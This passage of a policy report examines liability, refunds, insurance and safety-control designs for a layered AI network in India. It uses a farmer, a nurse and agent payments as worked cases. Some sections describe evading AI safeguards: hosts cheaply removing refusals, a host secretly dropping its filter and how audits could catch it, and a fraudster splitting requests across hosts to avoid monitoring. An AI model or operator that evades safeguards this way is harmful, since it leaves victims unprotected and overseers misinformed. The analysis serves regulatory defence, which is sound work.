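Some fraud may also have moved abroad. Scams that send money to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics calculates what would follow if the rule caused all of this growth:

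- The measured fall in fraud is £73 million a year, and scams that victims are slow to report might add £18 million.
- Subtracting the £39 million that moved abroad leaves £52 million.
- Firms' extra costs are £44–56 million, so the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is likely higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. The gain to victims is much more certain than the gain to the country as a whole.

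The regulator sees no sign that guaranteed refunds have made customers much less careful, and firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. However, only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the policy, and the rest couldn't have taken more risks because of it. Some people predicted before the rule that refunds would make customers reckless, and this concern could become more serious as awareness grows.

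The British rule also does not cover the companies through which fraudsters find their victims. Fraud that starts on online platforms accounts for 69% of cases and 30% of the money lost, and fraud that starts with calls and texts accounts for another 12% of cases and 31% of the money. In the Payment Systems Regulator's announcement of the findings, its head, David Geale, called for a "step-change" by technology and telecom companies. An AI host that helped a fraudster write the messages would also pay nothing under this rule.

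### Singapore's ordered list

Singapore does make telecom companies pay in some cases. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which someone enters their login details on a fake website. It gives banks and telecom companies specific duties, then assigns the loss in a fixed order:

1. If the bank failed in one of its duties, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the whole loss.
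2. If the bank did everything required but the telecom company didn't, for example because it failed to filter texts with known malicious links, the telecom company bears the whole loss.
3. If both did their duty, the customer bears it.

Such an order could work well in an AI network, where the rulebook would assign each check to a named party. An investigator would only have to establish whether the host ran its required filter, not how much of the harm the filter might have prevented.

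But the victim gets nothing if everyone followed the rules and the rules were inadequate. A telecom company also has less to fear if the bank is likely to fail first. And the framework doesn't cover people who are tricked into sending money themselves.

| Rules | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the cost in the end | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, unauthorised payments | The customer's bank, by the next business day | The bank, an app at fault or a grossly negligent customer | The bank must prove the customer's negligence, and the app's company that its own part worked |
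| India, from January 2027 | The customer's bank, after up to 45 days for domestic cases | It depends on the cause; for careless customers' small losses, mainly the depositors' fund | The bank must prove the customer's liability |
| Britain | The sending firm, usually within five business days | Both firms equally, up to the limit | The sending firm must prove gross carelessness |
| Singapore | Whichever company failed in its duty | The same company, or the customer if neither failed | The bank and telecom company investigate their own compliance |

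### What AI law offers a victim today

The EU's AI Act places duties on several of the companies behind an AI answer, but it doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have generally had to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open models. App providers, and organisations that use AI systems in their work, face most of their duties only if the system is "high-risk". The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include farming advice, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the farmer's app even then.

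The Act also covers companies that alter someone else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company generally takes on the developer's duties only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A host could therefore remove them without legally becoming the model's developer, while the original developer could fairly say that it doesn't control the copy.

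Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies too much on each company in the chain passing information to the next, which doesn't solve fragmented responsibility. They write about AI agents, but a layered network would have this problem even with an ordinary chatbot.

In Europe, compensation comes from other laws. A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, lets people claim for damage from defective software, including AI, without proving that its maker was negligent. Two limits would matter to a farmer. The directive excludes property that people use only for work, which would rule out a commercial crop. Its preamble also says that mere information is not a product, so a company could argue that a wrong dose is bad information and not a defect.

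India has no statute on liability for AI. The AI Governance Guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws. They suggest graded liability, which would depend on an organisation's function, the level of risk and the care it took. This suits a layered network, but a court would still have to decide whether the app provider or the host should pay for a ruined crop.

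The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 excludes free services, so someone harmed by a free advice app might have to bring an ordinary negligence case in the civil courts, which are slow.

Section 43A of the Information Technology Act currently lets people claim compensation from a company whose poor security exposes their sensitive data. In May 2027, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act will remove that section and rely on penalties that go to the government. If a host leaked the farmer's conversations after that, it could face a large fine, but the farmer would get no compensation under either Act.

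### Would filtering cost a switch its legal protection?

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act also shields intermediaries from liability for the content of information they store or carry for others. Internet providers and web hosts are typical intermediaries.

A compute provider resembles a web host, so it probably qualifies. A model host is a harder case because, although it receives the farmer's question on someone else's behalf, its own machines generate the answer, which is hard to describe as a third party's information. India's AI guidelines raise similar doubts about systems that generate or modify content. The switch has a stronger case for qualifying than the model host, because it carries other people's questions to other people's models.

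To keep its protection, the switch operator must take due care and follow the government's rules for intermediaries. It must also show either that it only provides access to a communication system, or that it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. Some safety controls would put that protection at greater risk than others.

| What the switch does | Risk to its protection |
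|---|---|
| Counts requests or suspends an app's key | Low, since it leaves the contents alone |
| Blocks a question on the compulsory list | Moderate, since a court might see this as selecting contents |
| Rewrites an answer or removes part of it | High, since this modifies the contents |
| Chooses a host, or reroutes flagged questions to a weaker model | Uncertain, since it may be choosing the receiver |

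Rules from 2021 make blocking less risky for an intermediary, because it doesn't lose its protection when it voluntarily removes certain kinds of unlawful content. But the rules were designed for published material such as social media posts, and they don't fit a private question about poison well.

In 2016, the Delhi High Court found that MySpace hadn't lost its protection just because its software automatically reformatted users' videos and inserted advertisements. Changing a pesticide dose goes much further, because it alters the message's meaning.

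Routing could therefore expose the operator to more liability than filtering. If the app specifies the host, the switch only delivers the question. If the app requests "any host running Kimi" and the switch picks one, the operator has arguably chosen the receiver, even if the operator never reads the question.

An intermediary also loses protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and fails to act. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court interpreted this as knowledge from a court order or a government notification. On that reading, a high score from the switch's own filter wouldn't count as knowledge, so installing a filter shouldn't make the operator liable for everything the filter flags.

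An operator that lost the protection wouldn't automatically be liable, because a victim would still have to show that the operator had broken a legal duty. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise the operator not to filter. The statute that sets up the network should remove this incentive to avoid filtering by stating that honest, careful filtering under the rulebook doesn't affect the operator's protection. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar provision for companies that voluntarily look for illegal content. The protection shouldn't extend to an operator that promises a filter and leaves it broken for a month.

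### Harms that no bank statement records

The ₹40,000 fraud is one of the easier AI harms to compensate because a bank recorded the loss. Compensation would be harder if the advice app told the farmer to use 200 millilitres of pesticide instead of 20 and the spray killed the cotton.

The size of this loss is open to argument. In an invented example, if the harvest would have sold for ₹1 lakh and cost ₹20,000 to pick, the farmer has lost ₹80,000. But pests might have destroyed 30% of it anyway, in which case the loss is ₹56,000. If the spray also made a farm worker ill, part of the harm has no market price.

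A rule that makes companies refund users before a dispute is settled is also harder to apply to app providers than to banks. A bank that wrongly refunds €700 has some chance of recovering it from an account it manages, but an app provider that pays ₹80,000 and later proves that the farmer misread the answer is unlikely to recover the money. Immediate payment therefore makes sense for small, capped amounts, but not for large claims whose cause is in dispute.

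Nearly everyone who loses money to bank fraud has a bank they can ask for a refund. But if someone uses an app's instructions to poison a neighbour's well, the neighbour has no such relationship with the app.

Even a well-informed victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm. The fraudster could have written the insurance message without a model, and the poisoner could have found the dose in a book. The crop might have been ruined because the speech software transcribed the question wrongly, the host ran a poor copy of the model, or the app supplied an outdated manual.

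Statistics don't necessarily solve this. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong doses in 10 answers out of 10,000, and a host's compressed copy does so in 15. The host is responsible for a third of the errors, but nobody can tell which ones. For each harmed farmer, there is only a one-in-three chance that the compression was the cause. A court that requires each farmer to show that compression was the more likely cause would reject every claim, and the host would pay nothing even though it certainly caused some of the harm.

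### A compensation fund

A fund can pay people who can't identify or sue the responsible company. India already uses one for hit-and-run accidents. If nobody can trace the driver, the scheme pays ₹2 lakh for a death and ₹50,000 for a serious injury. The amounts are fixed, which avoids long arguments about how much a loss is worth.

A large network could easily raise the money. At UPI's volume of about 20 billion calls a month, a levy of a tenth of a paisa per call would raise ₹24 crore a year, enough for 9,600 payments of ₹25,000.

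The harder task is deciding who qualifies. A hit-and-run victim can usually show that a vehicle was involved, but the neighbour with the poisoned well can't show that the poisoner consulted a model. A fund only for AI harms would reject many of the outsiders who need it most. India's states already run compensation schemes for crime victims, and contributing to those would help more of these people than a separate AI fund.

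A flat levy would also charge careful and careless hosts the same amount, so it wouldn't reward safety. The fund should be able to recover its payments from a member that broke the rules. For money stolen through bank fraud, the network should let the banks pay first, so that the farmer doesn't have to make two claims. If a host had ignored a warning about the fraudster, the banks and the Reserve Bank could then recover part of their costs from that host.

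### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover larger claims than a small host or app provider could pay from its own funds. It can also encourage safety, since an insurer may charge less for an app with a good record or refuse to cover a host that fails an audit. India has required insurance for dangerous industries before. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, Parliament passed the Public Liability Insurance Act, 1991, which requires companies that handle hazardous substances to carry insurance and pay fixed relief without proof of fault. Lawmakers can set fixed amounts very low, as they did with the original payment of ₹25,000 for a death.

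The main difficulty with insuring AI is that many claims may come at once. Suppose 1,000 apps each have a 1% chance of causing ₹1 crore of harm in a year. If their failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling ₹10 crore, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the apps use the same model and a single defect would make them all fail together, the average cost is still ₹10 crore a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay ₹1,000 crore.

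Insurers may respond by charging small apps too much or excluding AI altogether, as some general liability policies already do. The rulebook could start with modest compulsory cover for injuries and property damage, and have the sponsoring host arrange one policy for all its small apps. A government guarantee could cover the rare year in which one popular model harmed thousands of people. The government should charge for this guarantee, because otherwise the public would subsidise the most widely used models.

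### Presumed fault when records are missing

Neither a fund nor an insurer can establish whether a host ran its filter or which copy of a model produced the fatal dose. The host has this information and the farmer doesn't. A rule could therefore treat a company as having failed in its duty if it can't produce a record the rulebook required it to keep. Similarly, under the EU's new product liability law, a court presumes that a company's product was defective if the company doesn't disclose evidence the court ordered it to.

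This would remove the temptation to discard inconvenient records. But if the required record were the full text of every conversation, companies would have a strong reason to store everyone's questions for years, which would conflict with the privacy protections that monitoring needs.

The host could keep much less. With each answer, it could send a signed receipt containing the time, the model's version, the filter's result and a hash of the question and answer. A disputed crop loss might then go like this:

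1. The farmer complains to the app provider and shows the answer saved on the phone.
2. The app provider calculates the hash again. If it matches the one in the receipt, the text is exactly what the host sent.
3. If the answer said 200 millilitres, the host has to show that it ran the certified version of the model. If it said 20, the app provider has to explain how the number changed afterwards.
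4. If either can't produce its required records, the investigator presumes that it failed in its duty.

At 500 bytes each, a month's receipts for 20 billion calls would take up about 10 terabytes, while storing the text would take 160 terabytes. A host's copy would contain no readable conversation, but the hash should include a random number so that nobody could identify a short question by guessing it. If the farmer had deleted the answer, the receipt alone couldn't show what it said, so the app should save answers on the user's phone by default.

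The presumption should cover only the failure of duty, so the farmer would still need evidence that the spray killed the crop, such as an inspection by an agricultural officer. The company should also be able to show that the missing record made no difference. Without these limits, a clerical error could make a host pay for a crop that died of drought.

For small losses, the app provider could pay the farmer a capped amount once the farmer shows the answer and the damage, without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault. It could then recover the money from the host if the host broke its duty or lost its records. If everyone followed the rules, the common fund should pay, so that the farmer isn't left with the loss, as a victim would be in Singapore. Larger claims would go to the insurers and, if necessary, the courts. This would give honest companies a reason to keep good records.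 Victims of a fraudster who runs a model at home would still depend on their banks.

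## Four ways to divide the controls, tested on five cases

An investigator can blame a host for a missing filter only if the rulebook made that host responsible for filtering. The rulebook could instead assign filtering to the switch operator or app providers, or divide the controls among all three. To compare these options, suppose a network has a switch, 50 hosts running open-weight models, and 5,000 apps. The models' trained refusals are the same under every option.

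| Control | Host design | Switch design | App design | Divided design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and suspension | Each host, for its own customers | Switch operator | Switch operator, after a basic identity check | Switch operator, after an audit |
| Filtering | Hosts | Switch operator | App providers | Hosts run a short compulsory filter, and apps add their own rules |
| Monitoring | Each host separately | Switch operator, using the full text | App providers, for their own users | Hosts, which share warnings through a separate body |
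| Can the switch operator read the text? | No | Yes | No | No |

The host design requires the fewest changes to how AI services already work. A host needs readable text to run a model, so no additional party sees the farmer's questions. The host can also stop an answer midway, and only it can use the low-compute probes that read a model's activations. A two-person start-up gets the same filter as a large company without building one.

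The best argument for the switch design is that competition can't weaken the controls. A host can't attract customers by being lax, and an offender faces the same controls at every host. The operator can correct a mistake for everyone in an afternoon. When something goes wrong, Parliament can question one organisation instead of dozens of companies that blame each other.

Supporters of the app design can point out that the same answer may be safe for one user and dangerous for another, and that the app provider is usually best placed to know which user is asking. Existing regulators could also do much of the supervision, since health officials already inspect clinics and the Reserve Bank supervises banks. A badly written rule would affect one app's users instead of the whole country.

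No layer meets all five conditions for enforcing a rule, so the divided design gives each layer the jobs it can do with the information it already has. The parties can also expose each other's failures, for example when the operator tests a host or an app provider complains about needless blocks. But they have to cooperate, and a harm that no party's duties cover can happen even if everyone does their job.

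### A nurse asks about an antidote

A farm worker collapses after spraying cotton. A nurse at a rural clinic needs to know within minutes how much atropine to give, and asks the clinic's app. Atropine is an antidote to a common group of insecticides, but it is also a poison. Severe cases can need many times the usual dose, so there is good reason to make a chatbot for the general public cautious.

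A needless block and a wrong dose could both harm the patient. The nurse would notice a block at once in any design, but might not recognise a wrong dose.

In the host design, a host could loosen its filter for the clinic, but the app provider would have to persuade every host it uses. In the switch design, a single approval would cover all 50 hosts, but a rejection would leave the clinic with no alternative on the network. Whoever runs the filter would be responsible for a wrongful block. Neither the hosts nor the switch operator could reliably catch a wrong dose, because the patient and the records are at the clinic.

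The app design works best in this case. The app's provider can verify that the user is a nurse, give the model the state's treatment guidelines, check the answer against the patient's weight and ask a doctor to confirm an unusual dose. The provider would then be responsible for the dose the app displays. However, a poisoner could build an app and claim it belongs to a clinic, and no other organisation would filter the app's questions.

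In the divided design, the switch operator confirms that the clinic exists before admitting its app. The host uses the nurse's professional certificate to confirm that a health worker is asking, and so applies a looser threshold. The app provider still checks the dose, and is responsible for a wrong one unless the host caused it by running the wrong version of the model. The host is also responsible for wrongly blocking a request.

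This would work less well for ASHAs, the village health workers who are often a patient's first contact, because that role doesn't put them on a nursing register. Unless state health departments issued them certificates, hosts would treat their questions like anyone else's. A certificate also can't change what a model has been trained to refuse, so the app provider might have to choose a different model.

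### A cheaper host with no filter

A host may be tempted to drop an expensive filter. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. A host that dropped such a filter could cut its price by about 19% and keep the same profit margin. Dropping a probe that added 1% would save only about 1%, which is hardly worth the risk of expulsion. Whoever writes the rulebook can therefore reduce cheating by choosing a cheap filter.

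The host design does badly in this case because each host checks itself. App providers would notice a lower bill but have little reason to ask why. Rivals might suspect something, but they couldn't inspect the host's machines. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as a threat from deployers, and lying about a filter is at least as easy. The host would be held responsible for any harm a victim could trace to it, but probably nobody would stop it before then.

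In the switch design, hosts have no compulsory filter to drop. The switch operator runs the filter and answers for its failures.

In the app design, the 5,000 app providers face the temptation instead. Inspectors who could do 200 audits a year could visit every host four times a year, but each app only once in 25 years. An app provider that dropped its filter would be held responsible for the harm, but again probably only after someone had suffered it.

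In the divided design, the switch operator can send test questions through ordinary accounts. But the model's own refusals might hide the missing filter. If the model itself refuses 80% of the test questions, only one in five reveals that the filter is missing, and the operator needs 14 questions for a 95% chance of detecting it. The rulebook could make this easier by requiring the filter to return a distinct notice whenever it blocks something. A refusal without the notice would then justify inspecting the host. If the filter was missing, the operator could suspend the host and send its traffic to others running the same model. The host would be responsible for harm caused while the filter was off.

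### One project, several hosts

Suppose someone planning to steal from bank customers asks one host for code that forwards text messages, another for a web page resembling a bank's login page, a third for messages to customers in Marathi and a fourth for a program to organise the replies. Each request could have an innocent purpose. If the project takes 40 requests and a reviewer would recognise it from any 15, dividing the requests equally leaves each host with only 10.

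In the host design, nobody would have enough evidence to notice, so the first warning would probably be a victim's complaint. In the switch design, the switch operator would have all 40 requests. If it could link them to one person, it could recognise the project and suspend that person's access. Someone with several phone numbers might still look like several users.

Under the app design, if the person uses a single app that sends requests to all four hosts, the app provider has the whole record and can close the account. If the person uses four apps, no provider has enough of the record to act.

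The divided design also benefits if the person stays in one app, and its shared warnings could help if any host became suspicious, but in this example none does. The switch operator could see that one pseudonym was using four hosts, but a programmer comparing prices would show the same pattern. To do better, the hosts would have to pool their text or report much weaker suspicions, which would expose many innocent people's questions or put those people on a list.

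The person would answer for the theft in every design, if the police could find them. A host or app provider should share the responsibility only if it ignored a warning or neglected a check.

The payments industry has made a little progress on sharing evidence between companies. IDPIC, the shared body for payment fraud, was running a pilot with eight banks in September, according to *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (Rao, 2026). UPI connects 703 banks, so fraudsters could still use the many banks outside the pilot.

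### An agent buys the wrong spray

Suppose the cotton farmer tells an AI agent to buy two litres of a spray once the price falls below ₹1,500. A week later, the agent pays ₹1,450 for a product with a similar name that doesn't work on the pest in the farmer's field. The seller is genuine, the agent has permission to pay and the price is within the limit.

UPI already has rules for payments like this. A feature called UPI Circle lets account holders authorise other people to pay from their accounts. Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*, explains that NPCI extended it in October 2025 to connected devices and software, including AI software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) lists the main checks:

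- The account holder's payment app gets consent through two-factor authentication, shows which devices and software the user has linked, and lets the user change limits or remove a link.
- The bank behind the agent's app reviews the software's security before accepting it and checks its identifier with each payment.
- The account holder's own bank checks the identifier again before releasing any money.

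The agent can spend up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month, but no more than ₹5,000 in total in the first 24 hours. It can pay only merchants in India. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) gives the same per-payment and monthly limits for trusted people, but software can spend much faster than a person. After the first day, a faulty agent could use up a month's allowance in three payments, perhaps within seconds. A user can link five devices or software profiles, which together could spend at most ₹75,000 a month.

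Some of these rules suit a smart television better than an agent in a data centre. For example, the user's phone must be near the new device when the user links them.

NPCI has reportedly been developing the Unified Agent Protocol for AI agents. It would register agents, verify that they are legitimate, and check whether a user has authorised them and within what limits, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*. The agents could come from shops, payment apps or assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. NPCI would validate each payment request without seeing what the user was buying, so it would miss the mistake in the choice of product and approve the ₹1,450 payment.

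The protocol would probably build on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which sets aside money in an account for several later payments. Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic AI payments on UPI* that banks currently let users reserve up to about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI could change this for agents. Users would set rules for when and how much an agent could pay, and the system would keep an audit trail. NPCI also planned rules on liability but had not disclosed them.

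The launch has slipped since these plans became public in July. NPCI planned to present the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September. The evening before, it told the industry that the launch was on hold pending clearance from the Reserve Bank, according to Business Standard. NPCI expected to spend a few months resolving concerns before seeking clearance again, and no public report of a launch had appeared by early December.

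Some agents can pay through UPI without the new protocol. Since June, a system from the payments company Pine Labs has let a customer approve an agent's spending once and then have the agent choose products and pay for them. ANI's *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026) reports that the first service to use it buys digital gold when the price reaches the customer's target.

### Signed records of what an agent may do

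To settle a dispute over the wrong spray, someone needs to know what the farmer actually authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed records for this purpose. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. If the farmer won't be present when the agent pays, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a process like this:

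1. The agent repeats what it thinks the farmer wants. The farmer approves this on a trusted screen, for example with a fingerprint, and signs an "open" mandate that states the conditions.
2. The agent finds a product, and the seller signs a record of the goods and price.
3. The agent "closes" the mandate by tying it to that purchase.
4. The seller receives the record of the goods, while the payment companies receive the record of the payment. Both can later serve as evidence.

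If the seller isn't sure that the purchase matches the request, it can make the farmer come back and confirm.

Software can check some of a mandate's conditions exactly, such as whether a purchase is of an allowed product, within a maximum price and made by a deadline. The wrong spray fails this check if the mandate allows only the right spray's registration number, but passes if the mandate says "a cotton spray for under ₹1,500".

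The signature therefore proves what the farmer approved, which may differ from what the farmer meant, but it is still much better evidence than a company's own log. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, explains that a related system from Mastercard and Google lets banks and sellers independently verify a user's instructions while each sees only the details it needs. This would suit UPI because NPCI doesn't want to see people's purchases. However, AP2 initially supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, and UPI is only on its roadmap.

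There is less agreement on who should pay for the farmer's spray. At an October panel covered by Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026), Amazon Pay's Nirav Kamdar argued that an agent itself can't be liable. The regulated company responsible for the agent could bear the loss if the agent exceeded the customer's clear consent, while the customer could bear it if their instructions lacked proper safeguards.

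This would be hard on the farmer, who may have only approved wording that the agent suggested. A fairer rule would make the app provider pay when its software writes a mandate too vague to distinguish two products. Existing rules don't clearly offer this protection. According to Dubey, liability under UPI Circle stays with the account holder. The Reserve Bank's rules on failed payments don't help either, because this payment succeeded.

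Banks would also struggle to notice the mistake. In a speech reported in Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), the Reserve Bank's Swaminathan J. asked how a bank could tell a payment the customer wanted from an agent's unintended use of valid credentials. He wants banks to enforce limits on agents and let customers revoke the agents' authority.

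Simpler automatic payments have already drawn complaints. In early 2026, the Reserve Bank asked NPCI to examine reports of unauthorised recurring payments and authorisations that were hard to cancel, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). A later Reserve Bank draft would require banks to give customers an emergency stop switch, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in November 2026. The switch could stop an agent from making further bad purchases, but the farmer probably wouldn't discover the first one until the bottle arrived.

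None of the four designs solves the problem. The host in the host design and the operator in the switch design can read the farmer's instruction and the agent's choice, but to catch a wrong choice they would have to know which spray kills which pest. Neither could recall the payment, because it travels over UPI's separate switch. In the app design, the app provider has the best chance of catching a wrong choice, because it can show the farmer the product and ask for confirmation before paying. The divided design keeps this check and adds signed records from the host. UPI's limits cap the loss, but a vague mandate could still let the payment through. In all four designs, responsibility would depend mainly on payment law and the wording of the mandate.

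### An order to block a march

Suppose a ministry tells the switch operator to block questions about a lawful farmers' march. In the switch design, one instruction could by that evening change the answers 5,000 apps give. Users might notice, and outside testers could confirm the blocking, but only a court or the ministry could reliably stop it. The ministry should answer for the order in court, but if the order were secret, users might not know whom to sue.

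In the host design, the operator can't carry out the order because it can't read the questions. The ministry would have to persuade the hosts instead, so the protection depends on having many hosts of similar size. Two apps handle 77% of UPI payments. If two hosts became as dominant in AI, the ministry could block most questions about the march by persuading only those two.

The app design spreads the decision most widely. Some of the 5,000 providers would probably comply, but their users could switch to others. A provider that complied would have to explain the block to its own users, and the ministry would still be accountable for the order.

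Under the divided design, the ministry has to approach the hosts too, and the hosts have to notify users of blocks. But the ministry could instead ask the switch operator to suspend any host that kept answering. Any switch operator has the technical power to cut off a member, and in the divided design suspension is also part of its job. A failed audit could serve as an excuse. Published reasons and an independent panel would help a host challenge the decision, but they would offer little protection if the ministry chose the panel's members.

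In the table, "good" means someone is likely to notice the problem and be able to stop it in time, "fair" means this depends on favourable conditions, and "poor" means it is unlikely.

| Case | Host design | Switch design | App design | Divided design | Who answers in the divided design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's question | Fair: each host decides how cautious to be | Fair: one approval covers all hosts, but a rejection leaves no alternative | Good: the provider can verify the nurse and check the dose | Good if all health workers can get certificates | The app provider for a wrong dose, or the host for a wrongful block or wrong model |
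| The missing filter | Poor: each host checks itself | Good: hosts have no compulsory filter to drop | Poor: inspectors can't visit 5,000 apps often | Good if the host can't recognise the operator's tests | The host |
| The divided project | Poor: no host has enough evidence | Good if the operator can link the requests to one person | Fair: it works if the person uses one app | Poor if the person uses several apps, because no host has enough evidence to send a warning | The offender, and any member that ignored a warning or neglected a check |
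| The wrong spray | Poor: the host may not recognise the mistake | Poor: the operator may not recognise it either | Fair: the provider can ask for confirmation | Poor if the mandate is vague, though limits cap the loss | The regulated company if the agent exceeded the mandate; otherwise possibly the farmer |
| The political block | Fair: it depends on having many independent hosts | Poor: one order affects every app | Fair: many providers would have to comply, but the operator could cut them off | Fair if hosts resist, but poor if the ministry can use suspension to punish them | The ministry, if someone can challenge the order in court |
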